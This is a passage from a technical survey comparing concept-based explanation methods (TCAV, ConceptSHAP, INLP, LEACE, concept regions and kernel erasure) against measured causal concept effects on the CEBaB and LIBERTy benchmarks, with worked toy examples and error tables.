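For a linear head, the two sides of the formula are equal. For example, when $v$ is the difference of means and the input is $(1, 1)$, $v \cdot h = 1.372$ and the derivative of the logit is $1.029$. The formula gives a change of $-1.412$, which lowers the logit from 2 to 0.588 and the output to 0.643, the same result as mean projection.

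The formula is less accurate for the probability itself, whose derivative at $(1, 1)$ is 0.108. This predicts a fall of 0.148, but the actual fall is 0.238. The logistic curve is fairly flat at a logit of 2 and becomes steeper toward 0, so the derivative at the starting point underestimates the change.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, put both quantities in one framework. They approximate a representation as a sum of concept vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient, and score the coefficients the way other methods score pixels. "Gradient times input" multiplies a coefficient by the output's derivative with respect to it, and "occlusion" sets the coefficient to zero and records the change in the output. With a linear head, the two give the same score. Fel and colleagues show that both are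 optimal on three measures of faithfulness when the concepts come from the penultimate layer. But those measures test a score against the effects of changing the representation, so if $v$ is half B, a score can perfectly predict the effect of removing $v$ and still be wrong about A.

The formula also explains why TCAV gives A a derivative of zero while INLP lowers the output to 0.5. INLP removes two directions at right angles, and with a linear head their contributions to the logit add up. For $(1, 1)$, they are

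$$-(1 \times 0) - (1 \times 2) = -2.$$

The whole change comes from $(0, 1)$, a direction that TCAV did not test when it used the support vector machine's vector for A.

LEACE reads A along $(1, 0)$ but subtracts $a$ times $(1, 0.6)$, so it changes the logit by

$$-a\,(0, 2) \cdot (1, 0.6) = -1.2a.$$

This is the derivative that TCAV computes with the difference of means, apart from the scaling of the vector. Both methods include the same contribution from B, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

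The factor $v \cdot h$ accounts for two further differences between TCAV and erasure. First, it changes sign between inputs. Removing the difference of means lowers the logit for $(1, 1)$ by 1.412 and raises it for $(-1, -1)$ by the same amount. TCAV counts a positive derivative for both, and its score is 1 even though the average change in the logit is zero.

Second, the factor depends on which point in the space counts as zero. Suppose the network stores an absent concept as $0$ instead of $-1$, and the head compensates by computing $\sigma(4h_2 - 2)$. The original outputs stay the same, and so do the outputs after LEACE, because LEACE measures $h$ from its average. But INLP now turns every representation into one where both concepts are absent. The output for $(1, 1)$ falls to 0.119 instead of 0.5, so the change in coding doubles the measured effect.

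### The disagreement grows with the correlation

The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of agreement between A and B. The true effect of A is zero in every row.

| A and B agree in | Derivative along the difference of means | ConceptSHAP value of A | Output for $(1, 1)$ after INLP | Output for $(1, 1)$ after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 80% | 1.03 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.690 |
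| 95% | 1.34 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.550 |

If the concepts are unrelated, every method correctly measures no effect for A. As the correlation increases, the errors of three of the methods grow gradually, while INLP's error reaches its maximum as soon as a probe can detect the correlation. In Kumar and colleagues' synthetic task, INLP needed fewer rounds to destroy the classifier's accuracy when the correlation was higher.

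Even without a correlation, the results would be hard to compare because they have different units and measure different things. The last column below gives the result for A at 80% agreement. The table also includes the causal concept effect for comparison.

| Quantity | What stays fixed | What changes | Unit | One input or a dataset? | Result for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal concept effect | the network, and everything in the input that the concept does not cause | the concept in the input | change in output | one counterfactual pair, or an average over many | 0 |
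| TCAV sensitivity | the head | $h$, by a tiny step along the CAV | logits per unit of distance in $h$ | one input | 0 or 1.03, depending on the vector |
| TCAV score | the head | $h$, by the same tiny step | share of inputs with a positive sensitivity | all inputs of one class | 0 or 1, depending on the vector |
| ConceptSHAP | the head and the concept directions | the set of available concept scores, and the map fitted to them | share of above-chance accuracy | a dataset | 0.3 with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ |
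| Erasure with INLP | the head, and the part of $h$ at right angles to the removed directions | the part of $h$ along those directions, which becomes zero | change in output or accuracy | one input for the output, a dataset for accuracy | 0.881 to 0.5 for $(1, 1)$ |
| Erasure with LEACE | the head, and the average of $h$ | $h$, by the smallest change that makes the class means equal | change in output or accuracy | one input for the output, a dataset for accuracy | 0.881 to 0.690 for $(1, 1)$ |

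## How close do the estimates come to measured concept effects?

In the two-number network, the effect of concept A is zero by construction. For a trained classifier, someone has to measure the effect, and Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB for this purpose. They took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and paid workers to rewrite them, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Each rewrite had a single goal, such as turning praise for the food into a complaint or removing any opinion about the noise. Each of the four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise) is positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means that the text expresses no opinion on it.

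Five workers labelled the concepts in each text, and five rated the text overall from 1 to 5 stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editor's goal. The researchers then trained several classifiers to predict the overall rating, using only one version of each training review so that the classifiers could not learn from the pairs.

On average, changing bad food to good food raises BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars and the workers' ratings by 1.84. The same change raises them by 1.42 and 0.98 stars for service, 1.27 and 0.93 for ambiance, and 0.75 and 0.72 for noise. Service and ambiance therefore seem to affect BERT's predictions more than people's ratings. An explanation of BERT should reproduce the effects on BERT's predictions, even where they differ from the effects on people's ratings.

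### Three ways to be wrong

The benchmark scores each method on single pairs of texts. The classifier outputs five probabilities, one per rating, so the measured effect $y$ of an edit is a list of five differences. The explanation method sees only the text before the edit and has to produce an estimate $e$ of the same form. Three distances compare the two:

$$1 - \frac{y \cdot e}{\lVert y\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}, \qquad \lVert y - e\rVert, \qquad \bigl|\,\lVert y\rVert - \lVert e\rVert\,\bigr|.$$

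The cosine distance compares only the directions and runs from 0 to 2. The norm difference compares only the sizes. The L2 distance depends on both.

Suppose an edit moves the probabilities from $(0, 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2)$ to $(0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0)$, so a probable 4-star review becomes a probable 2-star review. The effect is $y = (0.2, 0.6, 0, -0.6, -0.2)$, which has length 0.89.

| Estimate | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
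|---|---|---|---|
| half the true effect | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| the true effect with its sign reversed | 2 | 1.79 | 0 |
| a tiny vector at right angles to the effect | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

An estimate can therefore be completely wrong despite a low norm difference, or far too small despite a low cosine distance.

### How the methods became estimators

None of the three methods outputs five probability differences, so Abraham and colleagues altered all of them. For TCAV, they used the raw derivative for each rating and passed it through tanh, as described earlier. This is a reasonable way to get a size, but a derivative is a rate per unit of distance in $h$. Predicting the effect of an edit also requires the distance and direction the edit moves $h$, and the altered method uses neither.

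The CAV's classifier separates reviews that express an opinion on the food, good or bad, from reviews that express none.

For ConceptSHAP, the researchers replaced accuracy with the classifier's probabilities for a single text. If $\eta(S)$ is now the output that the head produces from the scores of the concepts in $S$, a concept's value is the average of $\eta(S \cup \{C\}) - \eta(S)$ over the orders in which concepts can be added. This departs further from the original method, where completeness uses the map from scores to representations that maximises accuracy. A list of five probabilities isn't a single number to maximise, so the result depends on how one trains the map. They also used the CAVs as concept directions instead of letting the algorithm discover its own, which seems fair because the benchmark covers four named concepts.

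The researchers had to alter INLP the least, because the change in output after erasure is already a list of differences. They ran ten rounds per concept, although four or five were enough to reduce the probe's accuracy to chance. Their formula subtracts the original output from the output of a second head trained on the erased representations, whereas amnesic probing keeps the original head. A new head can recover part of the rating from the remaining information, so this version probably understates how much the original head depended on the concept.

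### The errors for BERT

The table gives the average errors for the five-rating BERT classifier. The random baseline takes the difference between two random lists of probabilities. The matched review baseline replaces the counterfactual with another real review that has the four concept labels the edited text should have. S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four labels, then changes one label. The last comparison is the difference in average output between reviews with the old value of the concept and reviews with the new value.

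| Method | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| matched review | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| difference of averages | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

TCAV predicts the direction of an effect no better than chance, and ConceptSHAP does worse. The matched review gives the smallest error in effect size, without any access to the inside of the network. Abraham and colleagues take the results to show that better explanation methods are needed, but note that the comparison is uneven. The matched review and S-Learner receive the goal of the edit and predicted labels for all four concepts, which TCAV, ConceptSHAP and INLP do not get.

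TCAV's L2 error and norm difference are almost equal, as in the last row of the toy table. This suggests that its estimates were far smaller than the effects, and that the effects had an average length of about 0.8. A method that always estimated zero effect would then have an L2 error of about 0.8, so INLP, at 0.80, and the matched review, at 0.81, do about as well as that method.

Small estimates would also account for a pattern that the paper doesn't explain. When the classifier only separates positive reviews from negative ones, TCAV's L2 error is 0.31, against 0.60 for the random baseline. Most edits barely change the output of such a coarse classifier, so estimates near zero are nearly right.

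### Why TCAV and ConceptSHAP miss the direction

Abraham and colleagues write that further analysis is needed to understand why the two methods struggle. The design of the CAV suggests one reason, though nobody has tested it on these classifiers. Let $F$ be $1$ if a review praises the food, $-1$ if it complains about it and $0$ if it has no opinion on it. Let $M$ be $1$ if the review has an opinion on the food and $0$ if not, and let $h = (F, M)$. If praise and complaints are equally common, $F$ averages zero both in reviews with an opinion on the food and in those without one. The difference of means is then $(0, 1)$, which represents only whether a review has an opinion on the food. With the head $3 + F$, the derivative along this vector is zero, although changing a complaint to praise adds two stars. The equal split is close to the real one, since 5,726 texts in CEBaB as a whole praise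 the food and 5,526 criticise it.

Real vectors are unlikely to be this clean. The four CAVs together have a completeness score above 0.9 for every classifier, so the scores along them must contain a good deal of information about sentiment. Complaints about noise also outnumber praise by 2,215 to 1,365, which could tilt the noise vector towards complaints.

Even with a perfect "good food" vector, the altered TCAV could not reliably estimate an edit's effect, because its formula contains the concept and the text but not the new value. A review with bad food gets the same estimate whether the edit makes the food good or removes any mention of it. Swapping the two texts of a pair reverses the sign of the measured effect but leaves the derivative about the same if the head is nearly linear. A cosine distance of $d$ then becomes about $2 - d$, so the average over both orders is about 1. A user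 who knows that an edit turns praise into complaint could reverse the derivative's sign. The score of 1.00 is therefore good evidence that a raw derivative does not estimate an edit's effect, but weak evidence against TCAV's vectors.

ConceptSHAP's estimates may have the wrong sign. For a review that praises the food, ConceptSHAP computes the output with the food score minus the output without it, which should favour high ratings. Deleting the praise or replacing it with a complaint has the opposite effect. Even a perfect attribution would then have a cosine distance near 2 for these edits, because the published formula doesn't reverse the sign. Reversing every estimate changes a distance of $d$ to $2 - d$, which would improve the BERT result from 1.11 to 0.89, still a poor result. The distances for GPT-2 and the LSTM (an older type of text network) would stay at 1.00.

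### What INLP's 0.59 is worth

INLP has the best cosine score for BERT, but it can imitate only edits that remove an opinion. Positive to unknown and negative to unknown are the only such edits among the six possible changes between a concept's three values. INLP cannot imitate a change between positive and negative, which is the difference in 3,841 of CEBaB's 9,768 edit pairs. Abraham and colleagues state that INLP can estimate only changes to "unknown", but they report one overall error and do not say whether they left out the other edits.

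Cosine distance can hide much of the error in estimates made by erasing a concept, because it compares the direction of effects and ignores their size. Suppose a model predicts a rating of $3 + F$ stars, where $F$ is 1 for good food and −1 for bad food. Changing good food to bad lowers the rating by 2 stars. Erasing the food concept sets $F$ to 0 and lowers the rating by only 1, so the estimate has the right direction but half the right size. This fits INLP's results, which have a low cosine error but a norm difference of 0.73, higher than the random baseline's. If a review starts without an opinion on the food, erasure has nothing to remove and cannot predict what adding praise would do.

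The low cosine error may also have little to do with the concept. If erasure only made the classifier less confident about the probable 4-star review, its output might become $(0.05, 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2)$. The estimate would then be $(0.05, 0.05, 0, -0.1, 0)$, and its cosine distance from the true effect would be 0.09, which is very low. Any damage that pulls outputs towards the middle lowers the ratings of good reviews and raises those of bad ones, and most edits to good and bad reviews shift their ratings in the same directions. Erasing random directions would show how much of the score comes from such damage, but the paper doesn't report this control.

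A year later, *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) used a better baseline than random probabilities. It picked a random review that had the new value of the edited concept, ignoring the other three concepts. For BERT, this gave a cosine distance of 0.62, against 0.58 for the paper's version of the matched review. The two distances are close partly because the measured effect and the random-review estimate subtract the same output. The measured effect is $f(x') - f(x)$, where $x'$ is the edited text, and the estimate is $f(r) - f(x)$, where $r$ is the random review. If the three outputs were uncorrelated and had the same variance $\sigma^2$, the inner product of the two differences would average $\sigma^2$ and their squared lengths $2\sigma^2$, giving a cosine of about 0.5. An estimate that subtracts $f(x)$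 can therefore get a distance of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 with almost no information about the concept's effect. This applies to INLP's estimate, which also subtracts $f(x)$, but not to those of TCAV and ConceptSHAP.

INLP's result also does not hold for other networks. Its cosine error is 0.58 for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, but 0.74 for the LSTM and 1.00 for GPT-2, and the paper does not explain the differences.

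### Learning from counterfactuals

The next studies on CEBaB mostly did not use concept directions. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a second network, the proxy, to reproduce the classifier's output on ordinary reviews. In one version, the proxy also receives reviews with an extra token that stands for an edit, such as "food becomes negative", and has to predict the classifier's output for the edited text. A second version instead reserves part of a hidden layer for each concept. To represent a change in food quality, the researchers replace the values in the food part with those from another review that has the new quality. This forces the proxy to keep what matters about food in that part.

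Wu and colleagues trained the proxies on 19,684 pairs made from the human edits. Since few datasets contain such edits, they also tried 74,574 pairs in which the second text is a different review with the right labels.

Gat and colleagues generated the missing text instead of predicting the output. They asked ChatGPT to change one concept while holding fixed the concepts that could confound the comparison, then ran the classifier on the result. They also fine-tuned T5, a much smaller language model, on the human edits. The table compares the two approaches on BERT. The top row shows the best earlier result for each measure, so it does not represent a single method.

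| Method | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| best earlier results | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| proxy, pairs of different reviews | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| proxy, human edits | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| fine-tuned T5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The proxy rows use the token version. The two papers test explanations of separately trained BERT classifiers, so small differences between their results mean little, but the gap to the earlier methods is large. More data alone does not account for this gap, since S-Learner's L2 error fell only from 0.74 to 0.73 when Wu and colleagues gave it the human edits as additional training texts. The improvement came from training on the classifier's response to an edit, which TCAV, ConceptSHAP and INLP do not use.

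However, these methods only estimate a concept's effect. A proxy predicts how the classifier would respond if the food were worse, but it doesn't locate food in the classifier's own representation, and rewriting a review doesn't involve looking inside the network at all. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants the effect. The methods also have practical drawbacks, since each classifier needs its own proxy and language models are slow and expensive to run on every text. Gat and colleagues therefore also trained a network to find the most suitable existing review, which is up to 1,000 times faster. Its L2 error for BERT was 0.70, lower than that of other kinds of matching but much higher than that of the rewritten texts.

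### Getting the order right

Many explanations give scores on a scale of their own, which makes a distance from the true effect hard to interpret. Gat and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement, order-faithfulness. An explanation method $E$ is order-faithful if, on average over datasets, it ranks any two changes as their causal concept effects do:

$$\mathbb{E}[E(c_1 \to c_1')] > \mathbb{E}[E(c_2 \to c_2')] \iff \mathrm{CaCE}(c_1 \to c_1') > \mathrm{CaCE}(c_2 \to c_2').$$

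They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always satisfy this if the approximate counterfactuals have the same expected output as the true intervention. Nothing guarantees that condition for a review that ChatGPT has rewritten. They also construct a case in which a method that uses only observed data fails, by adding a hidden common cause that reverses the order of two effects without changing the data.

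In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues turned the requirement into a score for single texts. Suppose that removing a headache from a patient's description changes the probabilities of migraine, sinusitis and influenza by $(-0.4, 0.1, 0.3)$, and removing a fever changes them by $(0.1, 0.2, -0.3)$. The difference between the two effects is $(-0.5, -0.1, 0.6)$. If an explanation estimates $(-0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$ for headache and $(0.1, 0, -0.1)$ for fever, its difference is $(-0.3, 0.1, 0.2)$. The signs of the two differences agree for two of the three diseases, so the explanation scores 0.67, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

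### LIBERTy's causal models

LIBERTy gets its counterfactuals from an explicit causal model and not from an editor. In the dataset on workplace violence, for example, a nurse's age $A$, coded 0 to 2, affects the years of experience $T$ through

$$T = \min(2, \max(0, \mathrm{round}(0.8A + \varepsilon_T))),$$

where $\varepsilon_T$ is random noise. If $\varepsilon_T = 0.1$, a nurse in the youngest group gets $T = 0$. Moving her to the oldest group while keeping the noise gives $0.8 \times 2 + 0.1 = 1.7$, which rounds to $T = 2$. Seniority depends on age and experience and may rise as well. GPT-4o then writes both texts from the resulting values, with the same template and the same invented biographical details, and with no randomness in its choice of words. The measured effect of age thus includes the effect of the experience that comes with it.

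The three datasets are:

- interviews with nurses, from which a classifier predicts whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence;
- posts on a medical forum, from which it predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza;
- personal statements from job applicants, which it sorts into three levels of quality.

The datasets contain between 932 and 1,317 counterfactual pairs each, and the texts average more than 300 words. Toker and colleagues explain five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 for the tasks, and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions.

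### Why LEACE ran on one dataset

LEACE, the erasure method that changes representations least, appears only in the disease dataset. Its estimate is the model's output after erasure minus the output before. Toker and colleagues argue that this difference matches a real change only if the concept can be absent. A headache can be absent from a post, but a change from female to male, or from one department to another, is between two values, and erasure corresponds to neither.

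The match is imperfect even for symptoms. Let $h$ be 1 if a post reports a headache and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the share of posts that report one. Removing the headache from a post changes $h$ from 1 to 0, but LEACE replaces every value of $h$ with the average, so it changes $h$ only from 1 to $p$. With a linear head, the estimate is therefore $1 - p$ times the true effect. A symptom with an effect of 0.4 that appears in 80% of posts would get an estimate of 0.08, while one with an effect of 0.2 that appears in 20% would get 0.16, so the symptom with the larger effect would get the smaller estimate even when LEACE works as intended.

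ConceptSHAP, using CAVs as its directions, is tested on all three datasets, but only on how it ranks concepts, because it describes a whole dataset rather than a single text. The next table covers the disease dataset and averages the published scores over the three fine-tuned models, the only ones that LEACE and ConceptSHAP could explain. The error is the mean of CEBaB's three distances. The last column is the share of symptom pairs that a method ranks in the right order by overall importance.

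| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness, single texts | Order-faithfulness, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| matching with a network fine-tuned on the task | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| matching on predicted concepts | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| matching with a general pretrained network | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP | – | – | 0.33 |

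On single texts, LEACE ranks the effects no better than guessing. Besides the shrinkage, a likely reason is that the symptoms are correlated, since they all depend on the same disease. Erasing one symptom therefore also removes part of what the representation holds about the others. LEACE does better on the overall ranking, where it beats two of the methods that use whole texts.

ConceptSHAP ranks only a third of the 21 pairs of symptoms correctly. On the other two datasets, it ranks 44% and 46% of pairs correctly, compared with 92% and 85% for matching with the fine-tuned network. Some of this error is expected because ConceptSHAP divides recoverable accuracy and makes overlapping symptoms share credit. Its values would still badly mislead a user who treated them as a ranking of effects.

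### Which result carries over?

Counterfactuals from a language model ranked first in CEBaB and near the bottom in LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute this to CEBaB's use of human-written edits as references. People and language models both make small edits to a given text, so a language model does well in CEBaB by editing as a person would. They conclude that CEBaB measures imitation of human editing and not causal effects. This conclusion is too strong, because if an edit changes only what a review says about the food, the resulting change in the classifier's output is a real effect of the food concept, whoever wrote the edit.

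LIBERTy also gives matching an advantage. GPT-4o wrote both the candidates for matching and the references, while Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote the competing counterfactuals without knowing the causal model's equations. The choice of prompt matters less. On the job applications, the four prompts had average errors between 0.54 and 0.59. Toker and colleagues call the prompt that distinguishes causes from consequences the best, but a prompt that lists all the concepts scores slightly better in their table.

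The ranking of the matching methods also changes between benchmarks. A fine-tuned network performs best in LIBERTy, but a similar one that Gat and colleagues had tried on CEBaB had a cosine error of 0.79 for BERT, worse than that of the random review. So far, the evidence favors some form of whole-text comparison over the altered TCAV and ConceptSHAP, but it doesn't show that one kind of comparison is best for every task.

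### Human edits and generated texts

Human editors may change more than the intended concept. One pair in CEBaB consists of two edits of the same review. One was meant to make the ambiance negative and reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!", with an overall rating of 1 star. The other was meant to remove any opinion on the ambiance and reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", with 5 stars. CEBaB labels the difference as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown, so a method that correctly predicted the effect of removing ambiance would get a large error. Such cases may be rare. In 176 instances, two workers edited the same review with the same goal, and the ratings of their versions usually differed by no more than one star. But both workers may still leave out a consequence of the change, such as a complaint about the price that worse food would have provoked, because the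 instructions told them to keep everything else constant.

Generated texts make the consequences of changing a concept explicit, but their quality depends on how well GPT-4o follows its instructions. In a check by 13 annotators, its texts expressed 94.2% of the specified concept values, but only 84.7% in the job applications. If a statement never mentions the applicant's age, changing the age in the causal model may have no effect on the classifier's output, even if the classifier uses age when it is stated. Removing the randomness from GPT-4o's output ensures that the same instructions always produce the same text, but a new concept value can still change wording unrelated to that concept, and those changes count towards the measured effect. The annotators rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility as original and counterfactual, which makes large unrelated changes unlikely but is little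 evidence about small ones that a classifier might pick up.

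## When is a concept not encoded as a single straight direction?

In most of the worked examples so far, each concept was stored as a number that moves $h$ along a fixed line, and the methods still went wrong, mainly because concepts were correlated. Real networks don't have to store concepts this simply. The hypothesis that they do is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is a family of hypotheses. For TCAV, ConceptSHAP and INLP, it helps to separate four assumptions, because each can fail while the others hold.

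| Assumption | TCAV | ConceptSHAP | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier can read the concept from $h$ | needed, since the CAV comes from such a classifier | partly needed, since each score is an inner product, but the learned map can combine scores | needed, since INLP stops when linear classifiers fail |
| The output responds linearly along the direction | needed if a tiny step is to stand for a real change | not needed | not needed |
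| One direction is enough | needed | not needed if the set contains several directions for the concept | not needed |
| The direction is the same in every context | needed | needed for each direction to keep its meaning | needed only if the training data leave out some contexts |

### A concept that linear probes miss

Suppose some reviewers are sarcastic. Let $a$ be $1$ if the wording is positive and $-1$ if it is negative, and let $b$ be $1$ if the writer is sincere and $-1$ if not. "Wonderful, cold soup again" has $a = 1$ and $b = -1$. The writer's real opinion of the food is the product $F = ab$, and the network stores $h = (a, b)$.

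If all four combinations are equally common, the reviews with good food are at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and those with bad food are at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both groups average $(0, 0)$, which meets the condition for linear guardedness, so logistic regression returns weights of zero and gives every review a 50% chance of good food. INLP removes nothing, and LEACE leaves $h$ unchanged. But a head that computes $3 + ab$ changes its rating by two stars whenever the opinion of the food changes.

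TCAV also misses the effect. The gradient of this head is $(b, a)$, so along a vector $(v_1, v_2)$ the two kinds of good-food review have sensitivities of $v_1 + v_2$ and $-(v_1 + v_2)$. The score is therefore 0.5 unless $v_1 + v_2 = 0$. This case contradicts a premise of the original TCAV work, repeated in *FastCAV* (2025), that a network has not sufficiently learned a concept if the linear classifier separates the examples poorly.

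The exact tie requires half the reviews to be sarcastic. If only 10% are, the class means differ by $(1.6, 0)$, and a probe based on the wording is right 90% of the time. A real concept of this kind is therefore more likely to lower a probe's accuracy than to reduce it to chance, and the errors would be concentrated in the sarcastic reviews. Someone who looked only at the 90% accuracy would probably accept the vector.

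One remedy is to let the concept be a curved function of the representation. *Concept Gradient* (2022) argues that fitting a linear model to a concept that isn't linear in the activations leads to inaccurate sensitivity scores. It fits a differentiable function $q(h)$ to the concept instead and asks how fast the output changes per unit of $q$:

$$\frac{\nabla g(h) \cdot \nabla q(h)}{\lVert \nabla q(h) \rVert^2}.$$

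With $q = ab$ and the head $3 + ab$, the gradients of $q$ and the head are both $(b, a)$, and the result is 1 for every review. Changing the food from $-1$ to $1$ should therefore add two stars, which is correct. A correlated concept in the examples can still distort $q$, just as it can distort a CAV.

### Regions instead of directions

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) uses a support vector machine with a kernel to separate the two sets of examples, so the boundary can be curved instead of flat. The whole region on the positive side is treated as the concept. In the sarcasm example, the region for good food would consist of two opposite corners of the square. The counterpart to the TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs whose representations lie inside the region.

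Concept activation regions handle concepts that form several clusters, and Crabbé and van der Schaar report that the method's scores match human annotations better than CAV scores do. If the kernel is suitable, rotating the representation space also doesn't change the result.

The drawback is that the score no longer involves the head. In the earlier example of the service-only rating $3 + S$, suppose again that food and service agree in 80% of reviews. Then 80% of the reviews that receive 4 stars praise the food, so a perfect region for "good food" gets a score of 0.8, although the food has no effect on the rating. TCAV with the vector $(1, 0)$ would have found a derivative of zero. A region shows which concepts accompany a class, and agreement with human annotations is evidence only of that. A flexible boundary can also fit a few dozen examples by chance, so its accuracy on new examples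 matters even more than it does for a linear probe.

### What nonlinear classifiers recover after erasure

Ravfogel and colleagues tried two nonlinear classifiers on the GloVe word vectors after INLP. A small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, but a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel did no better than guessing. One failed nonlinear classifier is therefore weak evidence that the information has gone. The neighbourhoods of words also kept much of their old structure. The correlation between the gender lean of a profession's vector and that of its 100 nearest neighbours was 0.852 before INLP and 0.734 afterwards.

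Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to erase such information by working in a larger space. A kernel is a measure of similarity between two vectors that equals an inner product of longer lists of features. For vectors with two coordinates, the kernel $(x \cdot y + 1)^2$ corresponds to the six features

$$1,\;\; \sqrt{2}\,x_1,\;\; \sqrt{2}\,x_2,\;\; x_1^2,\;\; x_2^2,\;\; \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2.$$

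The last one contains the product, so the food opinion in the sarcasm example is a single coordinate of this space, and a linear eraser can remove it there. The researchers trained a projection against a predictor on such features, as in R-LACE.

The researchers then have to convert the erased features back into an ordinary vector, which may be impossible to do exactly. For example, no vector has $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 x_2 = 0$. They trained a small network to find a vector whose features come close to the erased ones.

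Before erasure, every kernel classifier tested predicted the gender lean of the GloVe words with more than 99% accuracy. The next table gives the range of average accuracies across the kernels used for erasure.

| Classifier applied after erasure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| the kernel used for erasure, with the same settings | 49–75% |
| linear | 54–65% |
| polynomial kernel, other settings | 98% |
| RBF kernel, other settings | 93–96% |
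| Laplace kernel, other settings | 89–94% |
| network with one hidden layer | 97% |

Erasure worked fairly well against the kernel it was built for but gave almost no protection against most others, even kernels of the same type with different settings. Combining several kernels did not help. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that each kernel and choice of settings implies a different set of features, so gender can remain linearly readable in one set after it has been erased from another.

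For example, suppose that after erasure a coordinate is $1$ or $-1$, equally often, in reviews with good food. In reviews with bad food, it is $2$ in a fifth of cases and $-0.5$ in the rest. In both groups, the average is 0 and the average square is 1. By the equal-means theorem, a linear classifier that uses only the value and its square can't have a lower loss than a constant guess. But the average cube is 0 for good food and 1.5 for bad food, so a linear classifier that also uses the cube can have a lower loss.

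This argument does not cover the RBF kernel, which has infinitely many features. The averages of those features agree only when the two distributions are identical, and then no classifier could succeed. The failure with the RBF kernel must therefore come from the inexact steps: approximating the kernel with 1,024 features and then finding an ordinary vector. Even the matching RBF classifier reached 69%.

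After linear erasure, nonlinear classifiers can still predict the gender labels. Ravfogel and colleagues regard this as concrete evidence that the vectors encode gender nonlinearly. The data don't quite support that conclusion, because the labels came from a linear direction and a nonlinear classifier may instead infer them from other properties, such as whether a word is a surname or a sports term.

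Replacing the original representation space with a new one can erase a concept more fully. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a series of encoders to minimise a kernel measure of dependence between the new representation and the unwanted attribute. They then tried to predict the attribute with several nonlinear classifiers and report the highest accuracy. On fine-tuned BERT, the best earlier method left this accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance, whereas theirs brought it close to chance on all three datasets. The loss in task accuracy varied with the model and with whether the encoders had access to the task labels. The more serious problem for explanation is that the model's own head was not built to take the new features as input, so the method cannot directly show what the existing classifier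 does without the concept. It could still help produce a fairer classifier.

### When the output levels off

Even a concept stored in a single coordinate can have an effect that a derivative misses. Let the output be $\sigma(10x)$, with $x = 1$ when the concept is present. The output is then 0.99995 and its derivative is

$$10\,\sigma(10)\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(10)\bigr) \approx 0.0005.$$

Extrapolating from the derivative gives a drop of about 0.0005 in the output when $x$ is removed. The output actually falls to 0.5, a drop roughly 1,100 times as large.

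TCAV avoids this problem because it differentiates the logit, $10x$, whose slope is 10 everywhere. But the same levelling off can happen earlier in the head. If the logit is $5\tanh(5x)$, its derivative at $x = 1$ is about 0.005, while setting $x$ to zero lowers the logit by about 5. The published TCAV score is unaffected because it uses only the derivative's sign, but it fails if a unit's output stops changing completely. If the logit is $\min(x, 0.5)$, the derivative at $x = 1$ is zero, which TCAV does not count as positive.

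INLP and ConceptSHAP do not use derivatives, so saturation doesn't affect them in this way.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and do the same with the months. In an idealised version, day $k$ has the representation

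$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

A linear probe can recognise Monday because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points on the circle from the rest. But no single direction corresponds to "one day later". The step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday have a cosine similarity of $-0.90$, so they point in almost opposite directions. The seven steps around the circle add up to zero, so a researcher who averaged the change in $h$ over all of them would conclude that the day has no direction.

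The circle is still linear in a weaker sense, since it lies in a plane. Engels and colleagues therefore test whether a plane represents one two-dimensional concept or two separate ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent in this way, and breeds of dog might never be active together. A circle can't be split in either way, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

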